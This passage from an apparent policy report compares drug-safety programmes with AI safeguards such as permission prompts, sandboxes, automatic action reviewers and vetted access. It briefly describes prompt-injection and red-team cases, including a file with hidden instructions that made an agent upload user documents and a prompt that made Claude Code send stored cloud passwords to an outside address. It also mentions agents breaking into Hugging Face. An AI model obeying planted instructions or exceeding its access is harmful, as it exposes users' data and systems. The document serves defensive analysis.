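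These rates don't show that doctors are careless, because if only one alert in 100 mattered, a perfect doctor would override 99% of them. Researchers have therefore asked pharmacists and doctors to review patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, between 63.4% and 100% of allergy alert overrides were judged appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, the range was 0% to 95%. The studies used different criteria and software, so it is hard to tell how much of that range is due to the doctors.

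"Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding an alert. Like the signatures for fast-acting fentanyl, this is an attestation and doesn't show that anyone monitored the patient.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care, after unimportant ones had been screened out. Prescribers accepted 40%. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart. At the same rate, about 4,700 of all the overrides in three years would have been inappropriate, although the heaviest overriders may have had a higher error rate than their colleagues.

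There is little evidence that the alerts prevent harm. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (2025). Alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing. The odds of the harmful interactions they targeted were 14% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the true effect could be a large benefit, no benefit or an increase in harm.

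### Alert fatigue

Suppose that one alert in 100 matters and a doctor sees 50 a day. The doctor then gets about one important alert every two days, along with 99 that are safe to ignore. Reading all 100 takes about 17 minutes at ten seconds each. A doctor who overrides every alert saves those 17 minutes, is right in 99 cases out of 100, and may never hear about the patient who came to harm.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows repeated alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes it as a shift from deliberate judgement to habit. The review cites a study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and couldn't establish that the number of alerts caused the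 difference.

When frequent alerts cause fatigue, showing fewer of them can improve safety as well as reduce friction. Over 200 working days, the doctor in the example sees 10,000 alerts, of which 100 matter. If the doctor acts on 20% of those 100, the software prevents 20 mistakes. If the hospital switches off 80% of the alerts, including five that matter, the doctor sees 2,000 alerts, of which 95 matter, or about one in 21. Acting on just over 21% of those 95 would prevent more than 20 mistakes.

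Although the hospital has loosened its safeguard, patients are safer if the doctor pays even slightly more attention as a result. Loosening an automatic filter has no such benefit because a filter doesn't get tired.

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units supports showing fewer alerts. The units switched at different times to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, the rate at which staff gave these combinations fell by 12% after statistical adjustment. But only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so part of the effect may have come from introducing alerts in the other four. The trial's main measure was which drugs patients received rather than whether the drugs harmed them.

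Sorting alerts by severity, known as tiering, seems to help too. In one large retrospective study, acceptance rose with severity, and in another hospital it increased after the software began tiering alerts. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient safety research, found moderately strong evidence linking improved or better-targeted alerts with fewer medication errors and less harm from drugs.

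Labeling alerts "severe" does not make doctors heed them if most of the alerts are still wrong. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* found high override rates even after hospitals had cut the number of alerts. At a large teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts that the software rated very severe, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Almost half of all the alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner. The software looked for interactions over too long a period, so it could flag drugs that a patient had taken one after the other. Correcting a single rule might therefore have removed a large share of the alerts.

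Pharmacists at that hospital reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. Doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, though they had overridden most of the software's alerts. The pharmacists presumably raised only the cases that mattered and could explain why. They also had to review about 30 other overrides for each one they raised.

### Coding agents that ask before acting

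A coding agent is an AI model that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. A mistaken command can delete files or send passwords to a stranger. At first, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and approval fatigue appeared within weeks, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

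Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of permission requests by August 2026. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure has the same weakness as the override rate in hospitals. A better test is to plant a request that the user should refuse.

Anthropic had a research company test this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary developer. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

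Many users also find ways to stop the requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about typed commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff had let the company's agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python" without asking. That permission covers almost any action, because Codex can write a Python program to carry it out.

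Some automatic approval may be sensible. New users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and Anthropic reports that experienced users do so about twice as often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, so they may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step. That works only if they notice a problem before the agent does something they can't undo.

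Checking the finished code is no substitute for checking each action a coding agent asks to take, because a deleted file or leaked password may leave no trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Awareness of the danger doesn't seem to be enough either. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices were more likely to approve actions this way, perhaps because they used agents more.

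### Confining the agent

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes limiting what a coding agent can do instead of asking the user to approve each step. Claude Code runs inside a sandbox, where the operating system lets it change files only in chosen folders and connect only to approved network addresses. It works freely within those limits, and the user decides only when it tries to go outside them. Both limits are necessary, because an agent with open network access could send out private files, and one that could change any file might disable the network limit.

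The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, and it confines the damage from a bad command to the chosen folders. Approving every request without reading it also gets the work done, but it lets the agent reach everything on the computer. OpenAI's experience is similar, with 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions in an illustrative sample staying inside the sandbox and needing no approval.

People may also pay more attention when they get fewer requests. A session that now has 60 requests would have about ten, so a dangerous one would arrive early, when Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous requests, compared with 5% later on. Since 17% is still poor, most of the protection has to come from the limits themselves.

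Someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need wider network access stop working. Data can also leak through a permitted address. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to connect to Anthropic's servers, and outside researchers showed that hidden instructions in a file could make it upload a user's documents to an attacker's account there. Anthropic now blocks uploads that don't carry the user's own session credentials.

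A sandbox can stop some attacks that a permission request can't. In a security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with instructions to collect stored cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Asking the employee for permission would probably have helped little, because the employee had supplied the instructions and believed they were routine. A sandbox that limited which folders Claude could read or which network addresses it could contact would have blocked the theft.

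### Letting another model approve

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a second AI model that approves or blocks risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and anything it flags goes to a slower check that reasons about the action. Adding the slower check cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic, but it also raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

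That 17% comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic later strengthened the system using attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The table lists the published miss rates, but the tests differ too much to rank the products.

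| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, 52 real overreaching actions | 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, Apollo's attacks, before and after strengthening | 12%, then 7% |
| Claude Code, commands shown to the paid testers | 11% |
| The paid testers themselves | 86.4% |
| Codex, artificial overreaching actions | 9.7% |
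| Codex, artificial attacks through hidden instructions | 0.7% for three types of attack, 9.8% for all types |

The paid testers refused only six dangerous commands that Claude Code's checker allowed. Sending every command to both would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have kept all the interruptions that automation was meant to remove.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and another AI model graded the harm. Both companies have a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping.

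People still get the cases that the automatic reviewer can't resolve. In OpenAI's sample, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions that needed review and rejected the other seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for important changes to live systems.

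### Making a person's review useful

A person who sees three requests instead of 720 has more time for each, but also needs to know what each action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the approval process had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

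*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes giving the reviewer both a command's text and a report of its effects, and keeping the results only if the reviewer approves. The reviewer in that design is another AI model, but a person could use the same report. It would be easier for them to refuse a command if the report showed that it deletes a database than if they had to work this out from a line of code.

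The reviewer also needs the right expertise. Anthropic thought developers could usually judge a command, but it didn't expect this of office workers, so it relied on fixed limits in Claude Cowork. Even experts need time, and Waymo's remote staff had little of it when requests piled up during San Francisco's power cut.

Refusing must also cause the reviewer little work or delay. A doctor who heeds an alert may have to find another drug, and "no reasonable alternatives" was a common reason for overriding one. A developer who rejects a command holds up their own work. By contrast, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task. Many of those rejections probably concern taste rather than safety, but a plan is easier to understand than a command, and rejecting it wastes little work. Automatic reviewers can also make refusal less disruptive by giving a reason that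 helps the agent find another way. At OpenAI, Codex recovers from more than half of its rejections without help.

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom. In more than half of the responses, developers wanted agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. If a developer can undo an action, approving it by mistake does less damage, so the reviewer can concentrate on the few actions that can't be undone.

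Reviewers may refuse too many requests if refusing has no consequences for them and only stops someone else's work. An organisation could check for both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals by occasionally adding cases with known answers to the queue, some dangerous and some harmless. Anthropic's experiment planted only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused every request would have had a perfect score.

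## What the cases share, where they differ, and what carries over to AI

The table sets the ten cases against the five questions. Leakage and harm share a column because few organisations measured both.

| Case | What was restricted | How it was checked | Leakage and harm | Cost to legitimate users | How it widened or ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin | Supply to patients who might be pregnant | Monthly test, then an authorisation number at the pharmacy | At least 516 pregnancies caught before treatment; others began during it | Missed deadlines, repeat waits, a failed website | FDA ordered looser rules in 2023, due in November 2026 |
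| Clozapine | Supply without a recent blood count | Pharmacist and registry, with weak enforcement after 2015 | Few deaths; the check's own share unclear | Interrupted treatment; some eligible patients went without | Fewer tests from 1998; programme removed in 2025 |
| Fast-acting fentanyl | Patients without opioid tolerance | Doctors' signatures until 2021, then records | A third to a half of patients lacked tolerance | Use by cancer patients fell too | Tightened in 2021; production ended in 2024 |
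| Natalizumab and alosetron | Patients outside defined groups | Registration; accredited centres for natalizumab | Brain infections fell once doctors could identify who was at risk | Patients outside the groups went without | Alosetron enrolment ended in 2023 |
| Dicamba | Weather, dates, distances, untrained users | Mostly users' own records | Damage continued under each new label | Few lawful spraying hours | Courts cancelled two approvals; the latest covers two seasons |
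| Twin-engine airliners | Distance from an airport | Engine shutdowns reported to the FAA | Shutdown rate at least halved | Longer routes | Distance grew as shutdown rates fell |
| Driverless cars | Roads, areas, weather | State permits and incident reports | Cars kept entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway rides | Opened in 2025, closed in 2026; no numerical test for return |
| Claude Fable 5 | Biology and cybersecurity | Automatic classifiers | Missed harm mostly unpublished | Over a third of one science test blocked | Partly reopened within three months |
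| Vetted AI access | Unverified users | Documents, attestation, monitoring | One leak on the first day; misuse rate unpublished | Small and foreign defenders struggle to qualify | Grew from about 50 organisations to open applications |
| Human review | Doubtful prescriptions and agent actions | A doctor or developer decides | Testers approved most planted dangerous commands | Constant interruptions | Fewer alerts, sandboxes, automatic reviewers |

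Restrictions were hardest to evade where someone other than the user checked a physical fact. A pharmacist needs a test result before dispensing isotretinoin, and an airline can't easily hide a stopped engine. Fentanyl prescribers and dicamba sprayers mostly vouched for themselves. Anthropic's red-team customers also vouch for themselves on the most important point, whether a system's owner has agreed to the attack.

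A strict check still fails if it measures the wrong thing. Pregnancy tests don't prevent conception, and wind limits do little about vapour that rises two days later. Before adding another check to a failing restriction, an organisation should find out whether the harm comes from people breaking the rules or following them.

Only the airliner case had a published number, so everyone knew in advance when the limit would change. In the other cases, limits changed in response to complaints, court rulings, accumulated experience or a new product. Some of those decisions were reasonable, but users could not plan for them and outsiders could not check them.

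The column on cost is the least reliable, because people who never apply leave no record. Pink Sheet's *Beyond The REMS* reports that, at the 2024 clozapine hearing, advisory committee members said evaluating such a programme sometimes requires looking outside it. The manufacturers had surveyed doctors who prescribed the drug under the programme and had therefore already completed its paperwork.

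### REMS programmes as a whole

Several of these cases were studied because something went wrong, so they may not be typical. The FDA's drug safety programmes (REMS) offer a broader test. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2013) reports that the FDA approved 199 of them between 2008 and 2011, and examines the 49 for which the FDA had reviewed a manufacturer's assessment.

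| Heaviest requirement | Met all goals | Did not | FDA could not tell | No verdict recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet for patients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Letters to doctors | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Elements to assure safe use | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| All 49 | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 |

The strictest programmes did worst, with one success among the nine that received a verdict. This doesn't show that leaflets prevent more harm, because a strict programme usually has more goals and had to meet every one to count as a success. Most of the failures also concerned what patients and doctors knew about the risks, so the results are weak evidence about injuries.

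Much of the uncertainty came from missing data. Manufacturers left out information the FDA had requested in 23 of the 49 assessments, and the agency had no power to penalise them for it. It could penalise late assessments, but had never done so. FDA staff had found 22 deficiencies in earlier assessments, and 19 of them appeared again in the next. The law required the agency to evaluate at least one of the strictest programmes each year, but by the end of 2011 it had evaluated only the one for isotretinoin.

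*Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMSs)* (Boudes, 2017) looked for newer evidence on 42 strict programmes and found no public data showing that they made drugs safer. Manufacturers or the FDA may have had unpublished data. The few existing studies mostly measured knowledge or compliance. After one course on opioid prescribing, participants' share of correct answers rose from 60% to 84%, but it was 69% when researchers retested some of them two months later.

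The way manufacturers planned their evaluations helps explain the gap. *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* (Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato, 2020) examined 18 assessment plans that the FDA had approved between 2014 and 2018. The plans had a median of 18 measures of how well people were carrying out the programme and 2.5 of its effectiveness, a category that included patients' knowledge as well as their health. AI companies' counts of approved users and blocked requests also describe how a restriction operates, and they do not show that it prevented any misuse.

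Later studies have had mixed results. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023) cites one that found poorly supported prescribing of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production did not change. Another found that unapproved use of eltrombopag, a drug for low platelet counts, fell while the programme covered it. The FDA later approved that use, so the programme may have kept some patients from a treatment that worked.

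For long-acting opioids, Sarpatwari and colleagues cite a study in which only 28% of prescribers had taken the training by 2016. Overdoses among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, fell after the training programme began, but the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of other efforts. In January 2020 the FDA disputed a Johns Hopkins study that had concluded the agency couldn't tell whether the programme worked (FDAnews, *FDA Fires Back at Study Critiquing Opioid REMS Strategy*, 2020). The HHS Office of Inspector General reached much the same conclusion as the study that year. It also found that in 2018 the FDA had changed the programme's goals from reducing harm to training prescribers, which is easier to measure.

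Sarpatwari and colleagues also interviewed 31 doctors who prescribed drugs under strict programmes. Most thought the programmes changed little, because they would have counselled and tested their patients anyway. But 28 of the 31 worked at academic medical centres, where doctors probably need such reminders least, and several expected more benefit for colleagues who rarely see the disease. One specialist admitted that "we probably would be a little slacker" without the monthly check.

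Given this record, AI companies can't cite REMS as proof that vetting and registration reduce harm, though the record doesn't show that strict programmes fail either.

### The programmes that ended in 2025

Besides clozapine's programme, the FDA removed several others in 2025. In April it ended those for three groups of endothelin receptor antagonists, which doctors mainly use to treat high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Animal studies had suggested that these drugs cause birth defects. According to the FDA's *Endothelin Receptor Antagonist REMS Information*, two decades of pregnancy data did not show this pattern in humans. The labels still warn against taking the drugs during pregnancy, and two related programmes continue because of the risk of liver damage.

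In June the FDA ended the programmes for six CAR-T therapies, which treat blood cancers with a patient's own modified immune cells. Hospitals no longer need special certification or proof that they keep the drug tocilizumab on site to treat severe reactions. The FDA's reason was that doctors had become better at recognising and managing those reactions. Manufacturers must still follow patients for 15 years to look for new cancers and other late effects.

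For clozapine, the FDA examined whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how often they tested patients. It concluded that the risk remained but that more doctors understood it. The FDA ended restrictions either because the danger was smaller than feared, as with the lung drugs, or because users had learned to handle it, as with CAR-T and clozapine. None of the three announcements gives an estimate of how much harm the programme had prevented.

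The CAR-T decision gave hospitals easier access without ending monitoring, since manufacturers still have to look for late harm. An AI company could similarly open a subject to everyone while continuing to monitor how people use it.

### Attackers look for the weakest gate

Most drug harms are accidents. A patient who conceives while taking isotretinoin isn't trying to get around the drug's safety programme, so a pharmacy that skips a step endangers only its own customers. By contrast, someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try every model and every kind of account.

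Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models, nine of which block 95% of dangerous requests while the tenth blocks 50%. If dangerous requests are spread evenly, as accidents might be, the companies together block 90.5%. But if attackers all find the tenth company, only 50% of their requests are blocked, and improving the other nine doesn't help. The same applies within one company if a small reseller or a supplier's account has weaker checks than the main product.

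Drug regulators have faced deliberate evasion too, mainly with opioids. Some people sought the drugs to abuse them, and the inspector general found that some manufacturers' deceptive marketing had undermined the opioid programmes' warnings. These programmes are therefore a closer precedent for AI misuse than the clozapine programme, but the FDA struggled to show that they reduced harm.

The drug analogy works better for AI accidents. When an honest customer's agent attacks the wrong system, the customer has not shopped around for a weak safeguard. Ordinary precautions, such as isolating the agent and limiting its permissions, can therefore help at each company that adopts them, even if others do not.

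### What a developer can see and take back

A drug maker can't see how a pill is used after the pharmacist dispenses it, and can't take back pills patients already have. An AI developer that runs its own model can inspect requests as they arrive, suspend one account within minutes, or withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A cautious trial of wider access is therefore easier to reverse than a drug approval. This favours widening access to a restricted subject in small steps, with a check after each.

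The same visibility could help AI developers avoid one of the main faults in the evidence on REMS, which is that FDA staff and manufacturers often had no data from before a programme began. Before deploying a new classifier, a developer can run past requests through it and have experts judge a sample of those it treats differently from the old one. The developer can also randomly assign low-risk users to different safeguards. Both methods could show whether a change mainly unblocked legitimate work, though neither would show how much harm followed outside the conversation.

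However, a developer that can see a request may not recognise its purpose. Customers with confidential data may also refuse to let the developer keep it, and an attacker who has received working instructions still has them after losing the account. If the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the advantage over drugs disappears because anyone with suitable computers can run a copy that the developer can't monitor or withdraw.

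Monitoring also costs money. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company under pressure to cut prices has a reason to spend less on a safeguard that most customers never notice.

### Restrictions that may last only months

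A patient can't avoid isotretinoin's pregnancy tests by switching brands, because all the manufacturers share one programme, whereas an AI company's restriction binds only its own customers.

If a fraction *s* of the attackers a restriction blocks get equally good help elsewhere, the restriction prevents only 1 − *s* of the misuse it appears to prevent. At *s* = 0.8, blocking 100 attackers stops only 20, so the burden on legitimate users per attacker stopped is five times what the company would calculate from its own figures. As rival models improve, *s* rises, but the burden on legitimate users may not fall.

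OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defenders before attackers have the same abilities. Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which also implies a short window. The window is useful only if defenders repair their software in time.

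AI models also change much faster than drugs. Clozapine is the same molecule it was in 1989, so each year's patients add to the evidence about it. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after less than three months, and the model was offline for 19 days of that time. Few people could have studied how users responded to its restrictions before a new model and new classifiers were introduced. Developers therefore need tests with results they can compare across models, or they will keep judging the current restriction by evidence about an earlier one.

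### Harm too rare to count

Natalizumab's manufacturer learned which patients were at risk of a brain infection from those who had already developed it. But nobody can wait for a series of AI-assisted biological attacks to find out which restrictions work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks as severe as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

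Suppose a restriction cuts the annual chance of such an incident from 2% to 1%. The chance of going ten years without one rises from about 82% to 90%. A decade without an incident is almost as likely without the restriction as with it, so we would learn very little from one about whether the restriction was worthwhile.

Aviation regulators solved a similar problem by counting shutdowns of a single engine, which were common enough to measure and could be used to calculate the risk of losing both engines. AI companies can count jailbreaks, stolen accounts and blocked attempts to build weapons. But nobody knows what share of successful jailbreaks would lead to a serious attack, so companies can't yet use a fall in jailbreaks to calculate how much the risk has fallen.

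Developers mostly test what a model could help someone do. OpenAI treats some models as having crossed a danger threshold when it can't rule out that they have, even without direct evidence. Capability tests resemble the animal studies that led to restrictions on the lung drugs. Those studies gave regulators a good reason to act early but turned out to be a poor guide to harm in humans. Capability tests could also overstate the danger, for example if a real attacker would fail at laboratory work that no test covers, or they could understate it. The FDA could correct its estimate of the lung drugs' risk using pregnancies that happened despite the rules. To correct an estimate of catastrophic risk, a developer would have to rely on better tests, such as supervised trials of whether people with a model's help can complete harmless versions of the difficult steps.

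### An FDA for AI

Some people have proposed that governments license the most advanced AI models the way the FDA licenses drugs. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines this idea, which it calls approval regulation. Under it, a company must run required experiments and then obtain a government licence that depends at least partly on the results.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that simply copying the drug approval system would work badly for AI. A drug is a defined product, but a model changes when someone retrains it or connects it to new tools. Regulators may not know what kinds of harm to test for, let alone how likely they are. The harm can also spread beyond the user, and several companies may share responsibility for building, adapting and running one system. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI, but expect regulators to learn from lighter rules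 and better testing methods first.

Regulators can license a product even when several companies build and operate it, as the FAA does when it approves each combination of aircraft and engine and then each airline that flies it. Uncertainty about the harm is a more serious objection, because a licence is only as reliable as the tests behind it.

The FDA could keep a drug off the market, but the record of REMS shows that it couldn't force manufacturers to supply all the data it needed once the drug was on sale. An AI regulator with the same powers might approve a model under sensible conditions and never learn whether they worked. Boudes also found that negotiating and running a REMS programme is especially hard for small manufacturers, which have to hire contractors. Licensing could likewise favour the largest AI companies.

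After the fentanyl programme's failures became public, an editorial described by RAPS proposed that the FDA design such programmes, a neutral organisation run them, manufacturers pay for this through fees, and the assessments be public. Each of these changes would suit AI access programmes, where the developer currently writes the rules, chooses the users and judges the results. An independent administrator could check applicants for several companies at once, which would spare defenders repeated applications and make it harder for a rejected attacker to try the next company. The administrator would need strong security, because one breach could give attackers access to several companies' models.

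Current rules require less. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework documents how OpenAI assesses risk and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the company still makes the decision to release.

### The case for loosening

The first argument for loosening restrictions is that nobody counts the benefits they prevent. A death caused by a restricted drug can be identified, but a suicide that clozapine might have prevented looks like any other suicide. Similarly, an attack that used an AI model would be widely reported, while a software flaw that a hospital missed because a filter blocked its supplier would not. Officials and companies who fear blame for visible harm will therefore tend to restrict too much.

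Restrictions can also push people towards less safe products. If a filter keeps blocking a security researcher, they may switch to a model with no filter or monitoring. The EPA made this argument for the newer dicamba products, but the damage continued, so offering a legal alternative is not enough if it also causes harm.

Restrictions also often outlast the reasons for them. *Removing the FDA's Boxed Hepatotoxicity Warning and Liver Function Testing Requirement* (2024) describes how the FDA dropped compulsory liver tests for ambrisentan, one of the lung drugs, in 2011. The drug's pregnancy rules, which were based on animal studies, lasted another 14 years. Politics can also prolong a restriction. Researchers who studied the rules on mifepristone, a drug used in abortions, found that political appointees twice overruled FDA scientists who had concluded that some of the requirements were unnecessary.

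Some rules were inconsistent from the start. Topiramate, for example, can cause birth defects. Boudes points out that the FDA required a strict programme when the drug was combined with another for weight loss, but none when doctors prescribed it for migraine, which mostly affects women of childbearing age. An AI company that blocks a question about viruses but answers the same question in a textbook exercise would invite a similar complaint.

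Worthy (2016), in *Don't sell out safety*, defends the programmes because they let patients with no good alternative use drugs with serious known risks. She opposed bills that would have required manufacturers to sell restricted drugs in ways she thought would weaken the safeguards. Her argument is convincing for a drug that would otherwise leave the market, but much weaker once doctors have years of experience with the drug and the FDA would keep it on sale even without a programme.

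The clozapine and CAR-T decisions support loosening at that later stage. They offer less support for removing a safeguard at launch, because the FDA relied on experience that doctors gained while the restrictions were in force. For AI, the case for loosening is good where a single miss does little damage or the same help is freely available. Where one miss could cause a catastrophe, the case is poor because the uncounted benefits would have to be enormous to outweigh that harm.

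### If a competitor drops its safeguards

AI companies have also reserved the right to relax safeguards because of what their competitors do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses the case in which another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI writes that in response "we may adjust our requirements", subject to four conditions:

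- It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer was already creating a serious risk, Anthropic's own contribution to it would be small. It said it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

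This reasoning follows from the effect of substitution. A company that keeps strict safeguards may also lose customers, and if it falls behind, it may lose its influence over how the industry behaves.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. One objection is that it could start a race to the bottom. Each company can call its own step small by measuring it against what others have already released. If ten successive adjustments each raised the total risk by 5%, every company might describe its own as not meaningful, but the ten adjustments together would raise the risk by 63%. The promise to stay more protective doesn't prevent this, because a company could keep that promise while lowering its safeguards to just above the weakest competitor's.

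The clause also lets OpenAI decide whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, though it has a commercial interest in the answer. Drug makers have no such option. If one manufacturer sold isotretinoin without pregnancy tests, the FDA would act against that manufacturer, and the others would still have to follow the rules. The requirement to announce any adjustment is the most useful of the four conditions because it gives outsiders a chance to object, though perhaps only after the change.

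Under a stricter rule in OpenAI's newer governance framework, the company won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. The rule has no exception for a competitor's release. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework alongside the newer one. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September, it still linked to the 2025 version. The clause on competitors' releases could therefore change or disappear in the next version.

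OpenAI's recent decisions have mostly gone the other way. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published in August, describes stronger monitoring and security after the Hugging Face break-in. The company also wants leading developers to act together, and governments to change developers' incentives, so that safety keeps pace with model capabilities. Common rules would remove much of the reason for the clause, because a company that kept its safeguards would no longer lose customers to one that dropped them. The rules would have to cover developers in other countries and anyone who publishes a comparable model's weights, or attackers could use those models instead.
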